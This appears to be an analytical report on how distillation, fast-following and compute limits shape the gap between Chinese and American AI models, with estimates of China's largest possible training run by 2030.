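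A better test would compare Chinese developers with similarly small ones elsewhere, such as Mistral and SKT, before and after each change in the export controls. If the controls prompted a design choice, Chinese developers should have adopted it sooner or more widely than the others, and Chinese developers with plenty of Nvidia chips should have needed it less. ByteDance would be a useful case because it has rented so many chips abroad, but it keeps the designs of its best models private.

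## Distillation and fast-following

Learning from a rival that is ahead helps the follower more than the leader, unlike most savings from better design. A developer can distill a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs, or fast-follow by reproducing a method soon after another developer has shown that it works. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, while fast-following may require little more than knowing that the method works. Epoch AI judges that distillation could reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not by enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

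### How distillation works

A developer first collects prompts, such as maths problems, programming tasks and everyday questions. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them, preferably with its reasoning written out. The developer discards wrong or unreadable answers, then trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest token by token. This last step, called supervised fine-tuning, works like pre-training but uses a far smaller set of better examples.

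Distillation also has an older, narrower meaning, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* describes as training the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, because the companies that sell access don't reveal enough of those probabilities. Outsiders have to train on the model's text output alone.

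### What DeepSeek measured

The best-documented distillation experiment is DeepSeek's own. In January 2025, the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected about 800,000 examples from R1, averaging 5,400 tokens each, and used them to fine-tune smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, and the team kept only correct answers to these.

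The set came to 4.3 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. One pass over the set with a 32-billion-parameter model takes 8.3e20 FLOP by the token formula. That is about 660 hours on a single H800 at 35% utilization, or $1,300 at $2 an hour. The figure excludes the cost of training R1, generating the examples, and pre-training the student, which Alibaba had already done.

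The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly. AIME is a maths competition for American secondary school students, MATH is a collection of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
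| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on both maths tests. It scored 34% on GPQA, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Small models can apparently learn from a few billion tokens how to work through maths problems, but they can store little scientific knowledge.

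How small a distilled model can be while nearly matching R1 depends on the test. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of R1's score with a fifth as many active parameters as R1. On AIME and GPQA, even the 32-billion-parameter student kept only 91% and 87%. MATH is also a poor test of the difference between the students and R1, because the strongest models had nearly solved it.

Distillation beat reinforcement learning alone for models of the same size, by 26 points on AIME but only 3 on MATH. The starting model also mattered. A distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly less than the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

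### How much computing power it saves

Epoch AI used these results to estimate how much less pre-training compute a distilled model needs to reach a given score. The estimated reduction was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. These estimates are too far apart to support much of a conclusion about general ability.

The broader evidence on how much distillation helps is thin. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers made other improvements too, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most sixfold. OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled from larger ones and probably have several times fewer parameters. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on questions that depend on recalling facts.

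If a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's computing power and distillation cuts the computing power it needs by a factor of three to five, the effective gap shrinks to about two- to threefold. This probably overstates the benefit, because American developers also distill their own best models. The Chinese developer gains an advantage only to the extent that its rival's model is a better teacher than its own.

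DeepSeek's paper describes training the Qwen students by ordinary fine-tuning on text, so a company that buys answers from a commercial service could do much the same. Epoch AI, in its note on the experiment, says instead that the students had access to R1's full probabilities, which would make the experiment a poor guide to what outsiders can do.

Distillation is also a way around a chip shortage, because it lets a developer use American computing power. Lambert observes that a developer with money but too few chips can pay for a stronger model's answers instead of generating training data on its own hardware.

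### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI said in January 2025 that groups in China were trying to replicate American models through distillation, and that it was reviewing whether DeepSeek had done so, according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*. Guo and colleagues say DeepSeek pre-trained V3 only on web pages and e-books. They say some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. Their account doesn't cover the later fine-tuning, where distillation usually takes place.

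The most detailed public accusation came on 23 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company alleged that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models. The token counts below use Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange:

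| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Implied tokens | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | reasoning, grading answers, handling politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | coding, tool use |

Lambert thinks DeepSeek's use would have had a negligible effect on its next model, while the amounts for the other two could have meaningfully improved theirs. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's volume alone doesn't show that the effect was negligible, because its implied total is not far below the 4.3 billion tokens used to train the Qwen models to reason. But those models started with little ability to reason at length, whereas DeepSeek already had R1, and only some of its exchanges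 concerned reasoning.

Anthropic, which supports export controls, argued that distillation strengthens the case for them because extracting capabilities at scale takes advanced chips. But fine-tuning on the extracted outputs takes few chips. Training a model with Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters on 400 billion tokens would take 7.7e22 FLOP, less than 3% of the compute used to pre-train K2. Chips matter much more for the pre-training beforehand and the reinforcement learning afterward.

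In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

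### How the two governments responded

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation.

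In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning to American developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

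Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. They may mean later updates of R1 and V3. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

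The agencies advise American companies to give suspected distillers altered or weaker answers, in some cases without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A company that does this will sometimes mistake honest customers for distillers and give them worse answers.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times). It also said that American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* In one reported case, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according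 to a South China Morning Post story cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). This case differs from the alleged use of fraudulent accounts because Moonshot lets anyone download K2.5.

By mid-October, Washington had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

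### What is proven

Chinese researchers have openly published work that distills American models. The Reuters investigation reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents. In one, a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

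The large campaigns are allegations that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic published totals and described how it identified each company but didn't publish the underlying records. Its most specific case is against MiniMax. Anthropic says it caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

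Nobody has publicly shown how much these exchanges improved any flagship model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor among several. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes in architecture instead. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, Lambert builds open models and his field relies on similar methods, so he has reason to play down the charge.

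A better test is what happens to Chinese models when distillation becomes harder. Reuters reported in November that Zhipu had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month, and an unnamed source attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Zhipu depended on American models to some degree. But the same source expected the new remote-access rule to cause further delay, and a company that misses a deadline has an incentive to blame Washington. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards mainly slow intermediate releases, which depend on fine-tuning, while limits on rented computing power would hurt the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

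The blog Interconnected, which is unrelated to Lambert's newsletter, argues that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers such as Moonshot and mild for large companies that have plenty of their own data.

### How quickly others followed o1

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. It showed that a model could solve much harder problems if it learned through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning. OpenAI published neither the reasoning nor the training method, but other developers released similar models within months:

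| Model | Developer | Release | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | January 2025 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 5 |

QwQ solved 50% of the AIME problems, and R1 solved 79.8%, about the same as o1's 79.2%. The Chinese developers were no slower than the American ones, despite having fewer chips.

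Release dates are an imperfect measure of how long copying takes. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and DeepSeek had already published GRPO, which it used for R1. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks.

DeepSeek showed that the method works without a stronger model's reasoning to learn from. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero, a predecessor of R1, by rewarding correct answers and a set format, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Since web text containing o1's answers might have helped, they repeated the training on a small Qwen maths model released before o1. It scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.6% for a conventionally fine-tuned version. These results don't rule out some distillation in R1, but they show that a developer who knew the idea could make it work.

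A fast follower mainly saves research, and the saving in computing power is easy to overstate. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4e24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. But about 3.3e24 of R1's total went into pre-training V3, its base model, so most of the difference comes from the base models.

The share of research and development computing spent on final training runs gives a rough ceiling for that saving. Denain and Wu estimate that for every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about $10.40 on research and development computing in total, Zhipu $8.10 and MiniMax $4.40. If following OpenAI and others explained the whole difference, it would have cut total spending per dollar of final training by a factor of 1.3 for Zhipu and 2.4 for MiniMax. Followers still have to run many experiments to find out which details matter.

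Fast-following also works in both directions, as it did with GRPO, and researchers move between companies.

### What copying can't supply

A distilled model needs a strong base. Training on DeepSeek's examples worked for Qwen models that Alibaba had already pre-trained, so distillation doesn't remove the need for a large cluster. Except in the case of its small maths model, reinforcement learning did little for the first small models DeepSeek tried, which had 7 and 16 billion parameters. It helped models with 32 billion or more.

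A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts and another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning, because imitating a teacher will then account for less of a model's final ability. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and researchers have found that some teachers' outputs make a student worse.

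A leader can prevent or limit distillation by keeping its best model for internal work, selling it only to selected customers, or hiding its reasoning, as Google did when it stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning. Withholding a model costs the leader revenue, so Lambert doubts that any large company will stop selling access to its models altogether.

A follower that learned a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, Epoch AI notes, while the rival kept working. A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which for a time outperformed the larger Opus model that had helped to train it. But Anthropic did that with its own models, data and chips. A Chinese developer would have to add its own improvements to pass the leader, and testing those takes computing power.

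## How far Chinese models trail and what explains it

On most broad tests, the best Chinese models are about six to eight months behind the best American ones. By a rough calculation, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power should be about ten months behind. Copying probably explains part of why the measured gap is smaller, and the rest may come from tests that make Chinese models look better than they are.

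### Epoch AI's index

A lag in months measures how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Calculating it requires a single score for each model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the ECI.

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and measured how long it had been since the leading American model scored no more than one point higher. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

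A second comparison covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the leading American ones are not. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model's main estimate has to be higher, the lag is six months. Open-weight models were also 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds the frontier has risen since September 2024.

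Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed on 18 November 2025. K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release and more than six months behind by 28 May. The uncertainty range for its score, 148 to 159, is wider than the 8-point gap.

### Government tests

In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI used a method from school exams that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, so that the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times better odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better.

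The gap varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school maths competition) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

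On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that developers could not easily train for. V4-Pro did much worse on both. But it also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public, so training for known tests is only part of the explanation. The maths tests are too easy to separate the best models.

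Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, came closer. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Zhipu had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind the frontier in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Open-weight models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. The seven-month estimate comes from longer simulated attacks, on which it matched only the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the main simulation, a 32-step attack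 on a company network, although Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and had not been the best model of its time.

A larger lag on long tasks would matter for companies that want models to work for hours without help. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned poorly.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap on that simulation but didn't close it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a separate set of 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models achieved it on 20.

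### The newest comparisons

By late 2026 the lag was still about the same. Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse, which explains some of the gap.

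Other reports describe a gap that has nearly closed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October.

Percentage gaps between scores are hard to interpret. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 from March 2023 is only 21% below GPT-5.5 Pro from April 2026, a difference few people would call small. Kimi K2.6 was 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro and more than five months behind. Scores on easy benchmarks also converge as every model approaches 100%.

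### What the measurements miss

Public tests can't include models that American companies keep to themselves. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, told a summit in Beijing that the gap may be widening for this reason, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and Chinese companies release theirs immediately, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one.

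Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones.

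Chinese models often cost less to use, even though they trail in capability. AISI estimated that one run of its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same online coffee shop, and El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that the work cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3. But OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $4.35, about the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max at $4.08. Most of the models built a shop that worked perfectly, so a customer with a task of that difficulty has little reason to pay for a frontier model.

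### The lag that a compute gap predicts

Better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips, so the useful measure here is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from those algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 4.8-fold for developers outside China, and better algorithms add a factor of three, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The factor of three is an assumption, a little higher than the 2.5-fold gain that Moonshot claims for the year between Kimi K2 and K3.

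Lag in months = 12 × log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)

For a tenfold gap in compute, this gives a lag of 12 × 1 ÷ 1.18, or about 10 months. Effective compute grows about 2.5-fold in four months, so a developer that trails by four months performs as if it had 2.5 times less compute, not ten times less. Something must be making up for the remaining factor of four.

The size of that offset depends on all three inputs:

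| Compute gap | Yearly growth | Predicted lag | Offset if the real lag is 4 months | 6.5 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 17 months | 5.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 12 months | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 10-fold | 15-fold | 10 months | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 30-fold | 8 months | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 7-fold | 15-fold | 9 months | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 16-fold | 15-fold | 12 months | 6.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
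| 20-fold | 15-fold | 13 months | 8.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

In Epoch AI's customs-based count, the two countries' shares of the world's chips differ by a factor of seven. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a sixteenfold difference and puts the lag of Chinese models at six and a half months. If Epoch AI's older trends had continued, a twentyfold gap between the countries' largest training runs would be near the top of the range.

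The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that growth is smooth, and that Chinese developers' methods are as good as American ones at any given time. If their methods were six months behind, the formula would give a lag of nearly 13 months for the tenfold gap.

Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8e24 FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6e25, about 11 times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower. Six months of better algorithms would account for a factor of about 1.7. Other factors would have to explain the remaining factor of five to seven, depending on whether two points counts as a real difference.

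### What could make up the difference

The choice of test affects the measured lag as much as anything the developers did. DeepSeek's own benchmarks implied a two-month lag for V4-Pro, and CAISI's implied eight. At the assumed growth rate, that six-month difference is a factor of 3.9, about as large as the offset that a four-month lag requires. Epoch AI's lenient rule also shortens the lag by two months. With a tenfold gap and a lag of six and a half to eight months, the offset to explain is only about twofold. If American companies also hold models back for three months, almost no offset remains.

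Distillation alone could offset a twofold gap in compute, since Epoch AI estimates that it cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold. Researchers at Graphistry suggested in their security evaluation of GLM-5.2 that Zhipu had illegally distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proven this, and Zhipu didn't respond to Axios.

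ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Their savings come from distillation, fast-following, cheaper copies of American training data, stolen secrets and gossip. By the formula, seven months of lag corresponds to almost a fivefold difference in compute. The 13 to 14 month estimate is hard to check because nobody can observe how China would do without following the United States.

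Efficient design explains little, because the formula already includes the assumption that Chinese developers' methods are as good as their rivals'. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in a year is slightly less than the yearly gain assumed for all developers. As published methods spread, they mostly keep the lag from growing, though they can also save developers who are behind some experiments.

Chinese developers may have more computing power than outsiders have counted, but probably not four times as much. The top of ChinaTalk's range for the whole country is only 1.7 times its central estimate. Zhipu and MiniMax also had to disclose their spending, so hidden chips probably don't explain their models.

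American developers don't put all their computing power into one model, which reduces their advantage in any single run. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used about an eighth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, yet it scored higher. Serving customers may take up a larger share of Chinese developers' chips than of American developers' chips. According to eWeek, Alibaba's Lin Junyang said that meeting daily demand already used the vast majority of Chinese developers' compute. If a Chinese developer had a tenth of its rival's chips and could spare a third of them for research, while the rival could spare two-thirds, the rival would have twenty times as many chips for research.

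The most likely explanations are therefore copying and tests that flatter Chinese models. The tests probably explain most of the difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month one. Copying must offset a factor of two if American developers have ten times as much compute, and a factor of three to five if they have 16 to 20 times as much. For the larger offset, distillation would have to be worth about as much as the highest estimates.

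### Widening or stable

Epoch AI suggested in April 2026 that the lag had been roughly stable because the overall compute gap hadn't changed much. It offered this only as a weak guess, since it had better data on training runs than on total computing budgets.

If the two groups' training runs had kept growing at the rates Epoch AI measured, the gap would have widened by about two months every year, adding some eight months to the early 2023 lag by late 2026. The measured lag hasn't grown like that, and it was longest in 2024. Either Chinese developers got better at making up for the shortage, or the largest runs are a poor guide to the best models. Epoch AI lends some support to the second explanation. It thinks that Grok 3, Grok 4 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro, all among the largest runs, were inefficient for their size.

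Tang's argument that the gap may be widening is harder to test because it concerns models that outsiders can't see. But he runs a company that competes with American developers for customers, so he has more reason to play the gap down than to exaggerate it. AISI's cyber results are the best evidence for a narrowing gap, but they cover only one skill. AISI also warns that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

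Events since October make a wider gap more likely. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that the lag could grow to nine months as American companies make distillation harder and the US government restricts chip rentals. American developers can also use their best models to speed up their research. Epoch AI expects that advantage to grow over the next few years, and it could widen the lag even if the compute gap stayed the same.

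## Estimating the largest Chinese training run by 2030

If the United States strictly enforces its export controls, a Chinese developer could have enough chips in 2030 for a training run of about 1.4e27 FLOP. If it instead allowed sales of better American chips, the limit could rise to about 4.7e27 FLOP. These limits are roughly 60 and 200 times the highest estimate for Kimi K3. They depend only on chip supply, and a developer may well train something much smaller.

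### The method

The estimate multiplies six numbers:

Largest run = chips in use × developer's share × run's share × peak speed × utilization × time

1. Chips in use. Start with the chips that Chinese developers have now, add each year's production, imports and rentals, and subtract chips that have worn out. Count them all in H100-equivalents.
2. Developer's share. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of what was operating at the end of 2025. The calculations here use 20% for the leading Chinese developer.
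3. Run's share. An equal split between training, experiments and inference would leave a third for training. Chinese developers seem to spend more of their chips on serving customers, so the calculations use a quarter.
4. Peak speed. One H100-equivalent performs 1e15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers.
5. Utilization. The calculations use 30%, which Huawei reached on its own chips.
6. Time. The run lasts 100 days.

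Steps 2 and 3 together give one run 5% of the chips available to Chinese developers. The size of real sites suggests this is possible but generous. DeepSeek's planned cluster and ByteDance's site in Malaysia each equal about 3% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4% of the same total.

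With these inputs, each H100-equivalent performs 2.6e21 FLOP during the run. A run of 1e27 FLOP therefore requires about 390,000 H100-equivalents and a national stock of 7.7 million. For a run of 1e28 FLOP, both figures are ten times as large.

The last step is to multiply the number of chips in the run by the power each one needs, and check whether a developer could get that much power at one site.

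### A base case from DeepSeek's planned cluster

DeepSeek's reported plan for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs is a good test case because it lets us skip the three most uncertain steps in the estimate. The chips would all belong to one developer and be at one site. In the tables, "sourced" means a published figure, "calculated" means a figure computed from published ones, and "assumed" means a guess.

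| Input or result | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DTs | 160,000 | sourced, from a reported plan |
| Peak speed on 8-bit numbers | 1e15 FLOP per second each | sourced |
| Utilization | 30% | sourced, from older Ascend chips |
| Time | 100 days | assumed |
| Run without interruptions | 4.1e26 FLOP | calculated |
| Time lost to failures and restarts | 60% | sourced, a pessimistic case |
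| Run with those losses | 1.7e26 FLOP | calculated |
| Site power | 220 to 310 MW | calculated |

The higher total is an upper limit, because Huawei measured the 30% on chips training with 16-bit numbers, and chips that switch to 8-bit numbers rarely get the full benefit of the extra speed. At 16-bit speed, the total for the same chips would be half as large.

The lower total is more realistic. It uses the low end of Cunningham's range for the share of time a large Ascend cluster makes progress. Cunningham separately estimates a run of K3's size on 50,000 of these chips. Scaling that estimate to 160,000 chips over 100 days gives 1.6e26 FLOP, with a range of 5e25 to 2.3e26.

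Heavy losses are plausible at this scale. If each chip failed once every five years on average, 160,000 chips would have a failure about every 16 minutes, more than three times as often as Meituan's cluster of 50,000. According to The Straits Times, Huawei says its SuperPoD technology will soon link up to 100,000 chips in a cluster, so a run on all 160,000 would have to span more than one cluster.

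DeepSeek has no current plans to train on these chips, according to TechNode (2026). The site may not open before late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Huawei also has to make the chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so DeepSeek's order would take half a year's output.

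Even if DeepSeek changed its mind, the cluster would be busy for much longer than the 100 days of the final run. If that run is a fifth of the computing a model needs, the whole program would occupy all 160,000 chips for 500 days.

### How many chips China could add

Epoch AI's Huawei forecast separates chips made with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from chips that depend on stockpiles and smuggling. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, but only about 120,000 of them would use Chinese-made HBM. Production using only Chinese-made HBM would reach just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

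| New chips, in millions of H100-equivalents | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, controls enforced | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2026 and 2028 sourced, 2027 calculated, the rest assumed |
| Huawei, memory breakthrough | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1 | 3.9 | 15 | as above, but 2029 calculated and 2030 sourced |
| Smuggled and rented American chips | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | calculated from an assumed 3% of Nvidia's output |
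| American chips sold legally | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 2027 and 2028 sourced but moved back a year, the rest calculated |

The dip in 2027 occurs because the stockpile of foreign memory runs out. It may be shallower in practice, because Huawei can keep making chips such as the 950PR, which Epoch AI believes uses ordinary memory. However, those chips suit inference better than training.

In the enforced case, Huawei's output doubles each year after 2028. Epoch AI forecasts almost threefold yearly growth for chips with Chinese memory, but the enforced case uses a lower rate, assuming that strict enforcement would also slow deliveries of chipmaking equipment. The breakthrough case uses the middle of the range from an optimistic Epoch AI calculation, which gives Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That calculation requires China to make 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30%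 of them for HBM.

Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, so a lithography breakthrough would probably come too late to affect the largest training run by then. The breakthrough scenario therefore depends only on a breakthrough in memory.

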